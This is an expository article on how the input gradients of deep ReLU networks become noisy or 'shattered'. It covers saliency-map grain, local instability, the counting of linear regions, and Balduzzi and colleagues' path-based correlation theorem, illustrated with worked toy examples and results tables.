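# Shattered and noisy input gradients in deep networks

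## What is an input gradient, and in what ways can it be noisy?

The input gradient of a neural network is a list of numbers, one for each input value, giving the rate at which one output changes as that value changes. In an image classifier, the input values are pixel intensities, and the output is usually the score for one class, such as "gazelle", before the network converts the scores into probabilities. If S(x) is the score of an image x, the input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives ∂S/∂x₁, ∂S/∂x₂ and so on. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its gradient has the same number of entries. A large entry means that a tiny change in that pixel intensity would change the score a lot.

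Some researchers study these numbers to explain a classifier's decisions, and they display the gradient as an image. Others want to train very deep networks, and training depends on the same kind of derivatives, computed with the chain rule from the output back through every layer. Both groups describe gradients as noisy, but they often mean different things.

An input gradient displayed as an image is called a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of a class score with one backward pass, took the absolute value of each entry, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They reasoned from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ measures how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights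 are the input gradient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give both a signed and an absolute version of the map. The choice matters when comparing maps, because a gradient and its negative have the same absolute map.

### Why the gradient of a ReLU network jumps

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. The slope of max(0, z) is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so in the backward pass each unit either passes the derivative through unchanged or blocks it.

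The record of which units are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern. Hold the pattern fixed and the whole network becomes linear. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) has the short derivation: replace each layer of ReLUs with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A network with two hidden layers is then

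S(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and its gradient is the product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. The input x affects this product only through the zeros and ones in D₁ and D₂. All inputs that share a pattern therefore share a gradient. They form a region of input space with flat sides, and the gradient can change only where x crosses from one region into another and some unit switches.

A network with two inputs and two units is small enough to work through by hand:

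f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Unit A receives x₁ − x₂, and unit B receives x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the input (0.52, 0.50), both receive 0.02, so both are on. There f equals 3(x₁ − x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), or x₁ − 5x₂ + 2, and the gradient is (1, −5). At (0.51, 0.52), A receives −0.01 and is off. This leaves only the term −2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), whose gradient is (−2, −2). Neither coordinate has changed by more than 0.02, and the output has changed continuously from 0.02 to −0.06. But the derivative for x₁ has changed sign, and a saliency map based on gradient magnitudes, which rated x₂ five times as important as x₁ at the first input, rates them equally at the second. Unit B is co-active for the two inputs, meaning that it is on for both, while A is not. The plane has two more regions, one with gradient (3, −3), where only A is on, and one with gradient (0, 0), where both units are off.

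The gradient does not always change at the border between two activation regions. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z everywhere, so its slope is 1 on both sides of zero even though both units switch there. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) therefore distinguishes activation regions from linear regions, since one linear region may contain several activation regions. Such cases are rare. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), activation regions that differ in the state of a single unit have different gradients for all settings of the weights except a set of measure zero.

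Smooth activation functions remove the jumps, but the gradient may still turn quickly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked out the case of a single unit, f(x) = H(w·x), with a smooth activation function H. The gradient is H′(w·x)·w, and between inputs x and x′ it changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Sharper curvature or larger weights thus allow the gradient to change faster. The ReLU is the limiting case, since all of its curvature sits at one point and the bound becomes infinite. In this one-unit model, the gradient is always a multiple of the same vector w, so it can grow, shrink or reverse, but the relative sizes of its components for different pixels stay fixed. Changing those relative sizes takes at least two units, as in the example above.

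### Initialization, batch normalization and skip connections

At initialization, before any training, a network's weights are random draws with mean zero. A ReLU that is off for half its inputs halves the variance of the signal at each layer, so researchers commonly draw the weights with variance 2/N, where N is the number of units per layer, to keep the signal at a steady size. Much of the theory of noisy gradients concerns networks at initialization, but the saliency maps that people look at nearly always come from trained networks, where the theory's results may not hold.

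Batch normalization is a layer that recentres and rescales the signal. Ioffe and Szegedy designed it to behave differently during and after training (*Batch Normalization*, 2015). In training mode, it subtracts the current batch's mean from each unit's value, divides by the batch's standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Convolutional layers compute one mean and one variance per channel, over all images in the batch and all positions in each image (*Modulating early visual processing by language*, 2017). In evaluation mode, the layer uses fixed statistics, usually running averages from training.

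With fixed statistics, a batch normalization layer is only a linear transformation, so everything in the previous section still holds. In training mode, the score of one image depends on the other images in its batch, and changing a pixel also changes the mean and standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation that changes with the input is not a linear operation, so the gradient may no longer be constant within a region.

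A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). Networks with skip connections are called residual networks, or ResNets. The derivative of x + F(x) is the identity plus the derivative of F, so part of the gradient bypasses the layer's switches. Below, "feedforward network" means a network without skip connections, as in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017).

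### Three things that people call noise

**Disagreement between inputs.** Take two different photographs and compute the gradient of the same output at each. The two gradients may have a lot in common or nothing at all. Balduzzi and colleagues defined the correlation of the derivatives ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ at inputs i and j as

R(i, j) = E[∇ᵢ∇ⱼ] / √(E[∇ᵢ²]·E[∇ⱼ²]),

where E is the average over random draws of the weights. "Shattered gradients" is their name for the loss of this correlation as depth grows.

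A single network has only one set of weights to average over, so they used a different measure for experiments on images. They placed the gradients of a batch side by side in a matrix and computed its effective rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The effective rank is 1 if all the gradients are multiples of one vector, and it equals the number of images if the gradients are all perpendicular to each other and equally long. They then divided the result by the effective rank of a matrix of random numbers to measure how close the gradients come to having no common structure.

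**Local change.** The gradient can differ greatly between an image and a nearly identical copy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed large swings in partial derivatives between images that look the same to a person. Researchers usually test for this by adding slight random noise to an image and comparing the gradients before and after. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, changed each input value by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level intensity scale, and averaged the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when they have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the two points of the toy network above, the cosine similarity is about 0.55.

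Other papers use other scores. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) compared two maps by the rank correlation of their pixels' importance and by the overlap of their most important pixels. Bhusal and colleagues used structural similarity, a score for how alike two pictures look. These scores are not interchangeable, because cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the gradient, rank correlation depends only on the order of the pixels by importance, and structural similarity depends on where in the picture the change falls.

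Low sensitivity to input noise is also weak evidence that a map is good. A map that ignores the image doesn't change when noise is added to the image. In the tests in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), such maps had a sensitivity of exactly 0.00, against 0.91 to 1.09 for three gradient-based methods.

**Grain** is the scatter of bright and dark pixels side by side in one map at one image, and it is what most people mean when they call a saliency map noisy. It is measured with the spatial power spectrum. A Fourier transform splits the map into wave patterns, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and the spectrum records the power at each frequency, averaged over directions. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) reduces the spectrum to its expected frequency, the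 integral of ω·P(ω) over all frequencies ω, where P(ω) is the power. This is strictly an average only if the total power has first been scaled to 1. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a straight line to the Fourier amplitudes, and a steeper downward slope means less fine detail.

Grain can also be measured without a Fourier transform. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) estimates noise by sliding a 3 × 3 filter over the map and averaging the squared responses. The filter's rows are (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1). It gives zero on any flat or evenly sloping patch, so it responds only to irregular detail. Its squared entries add up to 36, so dividing the average by 36 gives the correct variance when the map is pure random noise.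 Both measures grow with the overall size of the gradient, so comparing networks fairly requires putting their maps on a common scale first.

### White noise, brown noise and autocorrelation

White noise is a sequence of values with no correlation between one position and the next, like a series of coin tosses scored +1 and −1. Brown noise is the running sum of white noise. If the tosses are +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, the running sum is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1. The sum changes by only 1 at each step, so nearby values are strongly correlated.

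White noise and brown noise have different autocorrelation functions. For a sequence g₁, g₂, … with mean m, the autocorrelation at lag k is the sum of (gᵢ − m)(gᵢ₊ₖ − m) divided by the sum of (gᵢ − m)². For white noise, it is 1 at lag zero and close to 0 at every other lag, while for brown noise it decreases slowly as the lag grows.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied these ideas to gradients in small random networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 and treated the results as a sequence. A linear network would give a flat line. With one hidden layer, the sequence resembles brown noise because the derivative is a running sum of random numbers. In their version, each unit i switches on when the input x passes a random threshold, and then adds its random output weight wᵢ to the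 derivative as x increases further. If 100 units are on at one input and 121 at another, the two sums share 100 terms, and their correlation is √(100/121), or about 0.91. With more layers, the sequence looks more like white noise, which their theorem on depth explains.

Here, short lags correspond to local changes in the gradient, and long lags to differences between the gradients at distant inputs. Brown noise differs a lot between distant points but changes very little from one point to the next, while white noise varies a lot at both scales.

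The input here is a single number, so there is no image in which the gradient could look grainy. The "white noise" in the shattering literature is variation in the gradient from one input to another, whereas the static in a saliency map is variation from one pixel to another. These are easily confused. For instance, Muzellec and colleagues cite *The Shattered Gradients Problem* among the earlier findings consistent with their own result on high spatial frequencies in saliency maps, although that paper's experiments compare gradients between inputs.

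### One kind without another

If a linear model's weights are independent random numbers, one per pixel, its saliency map looks like television static, because its gradient is the weight vector. The map is the same for every image, so the gradient's cosine similarity under small perturbations and its correlation between any two inputs are both exactly 1. The map is as grainy as a random map can be, but the other two kinds of noise are absent. Rearranging the same weights so that large ones are next to large ones makes the map smooth without changing the cosine similarity or the correlation, because neither depends on where the pixels are.

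A single ReLU can produce the opposite case. Let L and R be the average brightness of the left and right halves of an image, and let the score be R + ReLU(L − R), which equals the larger of the two. If the left half is brighter, the gradient is constant over the left half and zero over the right. If the right half is brighter, the reverse is true. Each map is smooth except for a single edge down the middle. But a barely visible change in the brightness of one half can switch which half is brighter, and the gradients before and after that change have cosine similarity 0.

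Mehrpanah and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of frequency, separating variation across the width and height of the gradient from variation in the network's output as pixel values change. They argue that, for networks trained on data such as images, sharp changes in the function produce fine detail in the gradient. The random linear model's gradient has fine detail even though its function has no sharp changes, so fine detail doesn't always mean that the function changes sharply.

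Jiang and Chen measured grain and stability in twelve ImageNet models, six of which are in the table, and their results show how far the two diverge in practice. Grain is the share of the log-magnitude spectrum above half the maximum frequency, and stability is the cosine similarity under noise of 1/255. Adversarial training means training on images altered to fool the network.

| Model | Training | Grain | Stability |
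|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | standard | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | standard | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | standard | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | adversarial | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B (Mo2022) | adversarial | 0.17 | 1.00 |

ConvNeXt-B has the grainiest gradient of all twelve models, but the second most stable among the eight classifiers with standard training. Swin-B's gradient is almost as grainy and by far the least stable. Adversarially trained models have gradients that are both less grainy and more stable, so a study that only compared them with standard models could easily mistake graininess and instability for a single property.

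The figures warrant some caution because they come from 200 images, and the grain column describes a gradient averaged over a batch, where detail peculiar to one image may cancel out. They also describe the gradient of the training loss, which is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the class scores, with weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. This gradient can change slightly even within one linear region of a ReLU network, where the gradient of a single score is constant.

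## How much does the gradient change when the input barely changes?

The best-known evidence that the gradient changes quickly between near-identical images is a single plot from 2017. Smilkov and colleagues took one image x and one sample of Gaussian noise ε, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each input value, and moved in a straight line from x to x + ε. The two endpoints look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. They plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values, and all three changed substantially along the line. Their ImageNet experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier.

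They divided each derivative by the largest entry of the gradient at the same point on the segment, to check that the swings were large relative to the whole gradient. But the largest entry also changes along the segment, so a swing in the ratio may come from the denominator. Having three colours helps a little, because they share a denominator and a change in it would scale all three curves by the same factor.

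The plot covers one image, one pixel and one direction of noise, and there are no figures for how large or how common such swings are across images. Smilkov and colleagues used it to support a broader conjecture, that saliency maps look grainy because the derivatives fluctuate at small scales in ways that mean little. They had obtained cleaner maps by averaging over noisy copies of an image, but they allowed that this might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. The plot also doesn't establish the conjecture, because it shows local change in the derivatives rather than grain in the maps. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still gave the same explanation for the noise in their own maps, citing the 2017 paper without measuring the fluctuations themselves.

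### How often does the gradient jump?

The gradient of a ReLU network changes only where a unit switches, so the number of linear regions along a segment limits the number of jumps. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a network with N units has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, and therefore at most 2ᴺ linear regions. For a single hidden layer with n units and n₀ inputs, the limit is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀), which is usually much lower. The toy network of the previous section, with two units and two inputs, reaches this limit with 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions.

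Depth raises the maximum because a layer can fold its input. Consider

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying t to its own output gives a function that rises and falls twice, and every further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers use 20 units and give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, with a slope that alternates between +1,024 and −1,024. A single layer of 20 units with one input gives at most 21 pieces. Montúfar and colleagues used the same kind of folding in many dimensions to show that the maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

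On average, randomly initialized networks come nowhere near this maximum, at which the gradient would jump constantly along even a very short segment. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of regions along a segment in these networks is roughly proportional to its length times the total number of units, so depth matters only through the number of units. They explain this by considering each unit separately. A unit switches where its input z crosses zero, and with a sensible initialization z changes at a moderate rate as x moves along the line. It can't swing back and forth over its whole range many times within a short distance, so on average each unit adds a roughly constant number of switches, however deep in the network it is.

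The folding construction avoids this limit only with carefully chosen weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that their high region counts were not isolated cases, because any network with a finite number of regions keeps at least that many under a small enough change to its weights. These results are compatible because the set of weights that gives an enormous number of regions has a volume above zero, but random initialization rarely lands in it.

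Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions exactly in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. At initialization, the number of regions along a line through the origin and a training image was very close to the number of units in the network. It dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data. They also counted regions in part of a plane through three training images. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units each (192 in total), they found on the order of 192² regions, or about 40,000, far below the upper limit of 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

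These low counts apply to lines and planes. For the whole input space, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) bounds the average number of patterns at initialization by the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, which is still enormous for images. When a network has no more units than inputs, as in the 192-unit network with 784 inputs, the bound is no better than order 2ᴺ for N units, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). The relevant count for a straight segment between two images is still the one along a line.

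The number of regions may also fall later in training, after the point where those experiments stopped. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* cites work in which the number dropped rather suddenly in the final phase of training, as the network became harder to fool with small input changes.

The nearest border can be close even when a line crosses few regions. The distance from an input x to the nearest border is the smallest value of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ over all units that affect the output. Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance at 10,000 random points and found averages between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, which is 0.002 to 0.008 for N = 192 units. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 784 pixels moves the image about 0.28, mostly parallel to any given border. The movement perpendicular to that border is normally distributed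 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The chance of crossing the nearest border is therefore roughly 20 to 40 per cent, and the other borders increase the chance that the gradient jumps at least once. An ImageNet classifier has millions of units, since each channel at each position counts as one, so the gradient very likely jumps many times along the 2017 segment.

### Many jumps can add up to little change

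The change in the gradient depends on both the number and the size of its jumps. If a thousand of a million units switch on or off, the gradient gains or loses a thousand small contributions and keeps the rest. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that some random networks are almost linear over short distances for this reason.

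Adversarial examples are small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output, here a change of sign. Even a linear function f(x) = w·x with a random w has them. In d dimensions, a random w is nearly perpendicular to x, so f(x) is typically only about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d. Moving x a distance s against the gradient lowers f by s·‖w‖, so a distance of about ‖x‖/√d brings f to zero. For an image with 150,528 input values, this is about 0.26 per cent of the length of x.

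The same argument works for a ReLU network if its gradient stays almost the same over that distance. To show that it does, Bartlett and colleagues wrote the difference between the gradients at x and a nearby input y as a sum with one term per layer. Each layer's term includes only the units that switch on or off between x and y, multiplied by the weights before and after them. Only units with inputs close to zero can switch, and a random network has few such units. With high probability, the resulting bound holds for every y within a certain radius, including those in the worst direction.

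The theorem assumes a fixed number of very wide layers. In the proof, the width of the narrowest layer must exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. No one could build a network that wide, so the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular network. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that near-linearity can't fully account for how very deep networks behave. When there are at least d³ layers, again very wide, the output is nearly constant over all inputs of a given length, with probability at least 0.9. They did not work out what happens at depths between these two cases. A nearly constant output also doesn't imply a steady gradient, because the gradient of tiny ripples can point in any direction.

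A rough calculation for very wide random networks gives an idea of the middle ground. Let θ be the angle in radians between x and y. For a small random perturbation, θ is close to the length of the perturbation divided by the length of x. A random unit that is on for x is off for y with probability θ/π, so each layer keeps a fraction 1 − θ/π of what the two gradients have in common. The angle also shrinks slowly with depth. Bartlett and colleagues use the formula

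cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ

for the angle θ′ after one more layer, which for small angles gives θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π). Combining the two effects over L hidden layers, the cosine similarity of the gradients is approximately (1 + Lθ/(3π))⁻³.

| Hidden layers | Similarity at θ = 0.0026 | Similarity at θ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The left-hand angle is 1/√d for the image above, the distance at which adversarial examples lie. The right-hand angle corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on pixel values with a root mean square of 0.5. How much the gradient changes depends on the product of depth and angle. A shallow random network is nearly linear at both distances. At 50 layers, the gradient's direction barely changes between the image and an adversarial example, but it changes noticeably under noise that a person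 wouldn't see.

Input dimension affects the gradient change through the angle between the original and perturbed inputs. Adding pixels brings adversarial examples relatively closer to the original input, because 1/√d shrinks, but noise of a fixed size per pixel produces the same angle at any resolution. So the theorem on near-linearity and the 2017 plot needn't conflict, even for a single network. However, the calculation leaves out biases, batch normalization, skip connections and training, all of which could change the numbers.

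### Input curvature in trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Researchers usually study this through input curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input changes. For a smooth function S, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, describes this curvature. A small step δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ. The largest possible change for a step of length r is r times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, while a random step of that length gives roughly r times the root mean square of the eigenvalues. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, an adversary can change the gradient far more than random noise of the same size does.

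Another common summary is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L with ‖∇S(x′) − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all pairs of inputs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses it to bound how much an explanation can change, but notes that it is generally intractable to compute for deep networks. Neither the Hessian nor the Lipschitz constant is much use for the class score of a ReLU network. The Hessian is zero inside every region and undefined at the borders, and the gradient jumps at the borders, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

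Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, took the gradient of the negative log-probability of a class instead of its score. Like the loss gradient in Jiang and Chen's measurements, it mixes the gradients of all the class scores and can change even where no unit switches. They searched for the small perturbation that turned this gradient most, scaling both gradients to length 1 and measuring the distance between them. That distance is 2·sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the gradients, so it runs from 0 to 2. (They also subtracted a very small penalty for changing the network's output.)

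They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with inputs scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. At 224 by 224 pixels, such inputs have a length of about 388, so the largest perturbation allowed, which had a length of 1, was about 0.26 per cent of the input, the same 1/√d as above. The average score was 0.61 with adversarial perturbations, equivalent to an angle of about 35 degrees and a cosine similarity of 0.81. With random perturbations it was 0.23, or about 0.97 in cosine similarity. The adversarial scores varied widely from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

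Jiang and Chen report a gradient cosine similarity of 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 under noise of up to 1/255 per input value. On the usual scaling for ImageNet, 1/255 is nearly 2 per cent of a standard deviation, several times the relative size of the perturbations on Imagenette. One would expect larger perturbations to lower the similarity, but the two studies used different training data, so perturbation size may not account for all of the difference.

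### The link with stochastic gradient descent

Mehrpanah and colleagues' main finding in 2026 was that the learning rate strongly affects these scores. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by repeatedly estimating the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples and moving the weights a short way downhill. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In a one-dimensional valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. At η = 0.1 and λ = 10, the weight lands exactly at the bottom, but at λ = 30 the factor is −2, so the weight overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. Training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, so a higher learning rate rules out sharper valleys.

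This limits curvature with respect to the weights, and a further argument connects it to the input. The first layer computes Wx. Changing x by δ changes this product by Wδ, and so does leaving x alone and changing the weights by Wδxᵀ/‖x‖². Any sensitivity to the input thus implies some sensitivity to the weights. For a network output z, the result is

(‖x‖²/‖W‖²)·‖∇ₓz‖² ≤ ‖∇_W z‖²,

and similar terms for later layers strengthen the bound. If a high learning rate keeps the right-hand side small, the input gradient has to be small as well, unless the factor on the left shrinks. Mehrpanah and colleagues assumed that this factor does not shrink as the learning rate rises, and checked the assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

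The experiments used high learning rates, close to the point where training becomes unstable. The exception was the final classifier in the vision transformers (ViT), which needed a lower rate. Training stopped at a set loss so that the networks being compared fitted the data about equally well. Lower scores mean more stable gradients.

| Data and network | Ordinary learning rate | High learning rate |
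|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| STL10, ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| STL10, ViT-Tiny | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The score fell in every case, though by very little for the transformer on STL10, a small dataset on which the transformers did not train reliably. Scores are not comparable across datasets, because a perturbation of length 1 is relatively larger for smaller images. Under random perturbations, the score for the ResNet-50 on Imagenette fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a much smaller improvement than in the adversarial test. The network's accuracy also rose, from 77 to 83 per cent.

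Directly penalizing large input gradients during training lowered the ResNet-50's adversarial score to 0.11, but training took about four times as long. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty made the ResNet-18 less stable, raising its score from 0.35 to 0.57, which suggests that making gradients smaller does not necessarily make them steadier.

The theory has a similar weakness. The bound above limits the size of the class scores' gradients, which controls only the curvature that comes from changes in the predicted probabilities. The rest comes from changes in the scores' gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues neglected this second part because a well-trained network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, but that makes the first part small too. They also assumed that the loss has continuous second derivatives, which is not true of a ReLU network at the borders between its linear regions.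 Their experiments do include the effect of units switching, because they compare gradients at two separate inputs. The evidence that a high learning rate steadies the gradient of a ReLU network therefore comes mainly from those experiments, which all used networks trained from scratch on fairly small datasets.

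## Why do gradients in deep random networks come to resemble white noise?

The gradient of an image classifier is hard to plot because it has thousands of entries and varies with the loss and the choice of images. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore began with the random networks described earlier, which have one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer. For each depth, they took the derivative at 256 points from −2 to 2 and averaged its autocorrelation over 20 runs.

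In shallow networks, the autocorrelation of the gradients resembles that of brown noise. With more layers, it soon drops close to zero at every nonzero lag, as for white noise. A true correlation of 0.01 would not show up in this amount of data, because a white-noise sequence of 256 values has chance autocorrelations of about 1/16 in either direction, and averaging over 20 runs only reduces this to about 0.014.

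### One hidden layer gives a random walk

The network with one hidden layer of N units is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ·ReLU(x − bᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ and thresholds bᵢ are random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/N. The derivative of f at x is the sum of wᵢ over all units with thresholds below x.

If we number the units in order of their thresholds, they switch on one after another as x increases, and stay on. When k of them are on, the derivative is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ, a random walk of k steps. If t = k/N is the fraction of units that are on, the variance of the walk is t. At two inputs with fractions s and t, where s is the smaller, the two sums share their first sN terms, and the remaining terms are independent of these. The covariance is therefore s and the correlation is √(s/t). The correlation is 0.99 between inputs with 50 and 51 per cent of the units on, and 0.33 between inputs with 10 and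 90 per cent on.

As N grows, the steps become smaller and more numerous. By Donsker's theorem, such a walk converges to Brownian motion, a continuous random process with this same covariance. Balduzzi and colleagues used the theorem to prove that the derivative tends to Brownian motion as the layer gets wider.

Their proof treats the derivative as a function of t instead of x because the thresholds are not evenly spaced. With a variance of 1/200, nearly all the thresholds lie within 0.2 of zero, so as a function of x the derivative would make nearly all its changes in the middle tenth of the interval and stay almost flat elsewhere. The resemblance to brown noise is exact only after stretching the horizontal axis so that the units switch on at an even rate.

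The covariance in this example is the number of units active for both inputs, divided by N. Two nearby inputs share nearly all their active units, so their derivatives are nearly equal. In deeper networks, a similar count applies to active paths through the network, which inputs share much less often.

### Twenty-four layers

The 24-layer network in the 2017 experiment differed from the one-layer network in more than depth. It also used mean-centring, which subtracts the batch mean as batch normalization does, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

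Balduzzi (2026) rebuilt this network in *Differential Functionalism*, a paper mainly about consciousness. The rebuilt network has 24 hidden layers of 200 ReLUs. The batch means stay fixed while the derivative is computed, so the network is still linear within each region, but the plotted derivative looks like white noise. Across random networks, the correlation between derivatives at neighbouring grid points, which are only 0.016 apart, is close to 1 with 2 layers but has disappeared by 24 layers.

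### Gradients as sums over paths

A path in a network runs through one unit in each layer. Its weight is the product of the connection weights along it, and it is active for a given input if all its units are on. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input value is the sum of the weights of all active paths that start at that value.

The toy network 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has two paths from x₂ to the output. The path through unit A has weight −1 × 3 = −3, and the path through unit B has weight 1 × (−2) = −2. The derivative with respect to x₂ is −5 when both units are on and −2 when only B is on. Differentiating the formula directly gave the same values earlier.

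If the connection weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the average weight of any path is zero. The product of the weights of two different paths with the same starting point also averages to zero, because at least one connection belongs to the first path but not to the second, and its weight has mean zero and is independent of everything else in the product. Distinct paths are therefore uncorrelated, even if they share most of their connections. The square of a single path's weight is a product of L squared connection weights, where L is the number of layers, so it averages to σ²ᴸ.

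This makes the covariance of two gradients easy to compute. Multiplying the gradient at input i by the gradient at input j gives one term for every pair of active paths, but only the terms in which both paths are the same survive the averaging. With σ² = 2/N, the usual choice for ReLU networks, this leaves

E[∇ᵢ∇ⱼ] = (number of co-active paths) × (2/N)ᴸ,

where a co-active path is one that is active for both inputs.

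Suppose that half the units in every layer are on for each of two inputs, and a quarter are on for both. Each input then has (N/2)ᴸ active paths, so the variance of its gradient is (N/2)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1. The two inputs have (N/4)ᴸ co-active paths, so the covariance is (N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 2⁻ᴸ. Since the variances are 1, this is also the correlation. This result is Theorem 1 in Balduzzi and colleagues' paper.

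At 10 layers the correlation is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. At 24 layers it is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With 200 units per layer, each input has 10⁴⁸ active paths in the 24-layer network, and two inputs share about 6 × 10⁴⁰ of them, or about one in 17 million. The two inputs have half of their active units in common in any single layer, but they share a path only if every unit on it is active for both.

The exact values rely on the simplifying assumptions that every layer has the same width and that the output is the sum of the units in the last layer. Balduzzi and colleagues noted that the exponential decay should persist under substantial changes to this setup, though the precise numbers would change. The same argument applies to the derivative with respect to a hidden unit, with L counting the layers between that unit and the output. Training depends on these derivatives because the derivative for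 a connection weight is the derivative for the unit it feeds, multiplied by a local factor.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the activation patterns as fixed while averaging over the weights, although in a real network the weights determine the patterns. The gap can be closed for the variance. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the gradient of a random ReLU network corresponds exactly to a product of random matrices in which each unit is on or off with probability one half. That result concerns one input at a time, so it doesn't settle the covariance between two inputs.

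### The typical-datapoints assumption

Balduzzi and colleagues call two inputs typical if they meet the condition above, with half the units in each layer on for each input and a quarter on for both. A quarter would be on for both if a fair coin flip set the state of every unit separately for each input. Random units without biases would give the same fraction if the signals from the two inputs were perpendicular when they reached each layer.

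The theorem assumes that all pairs of inputs are typical. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged that some pairs are not, but found that the assumption holds on average in networks with batch normalization, though not in networks without it.

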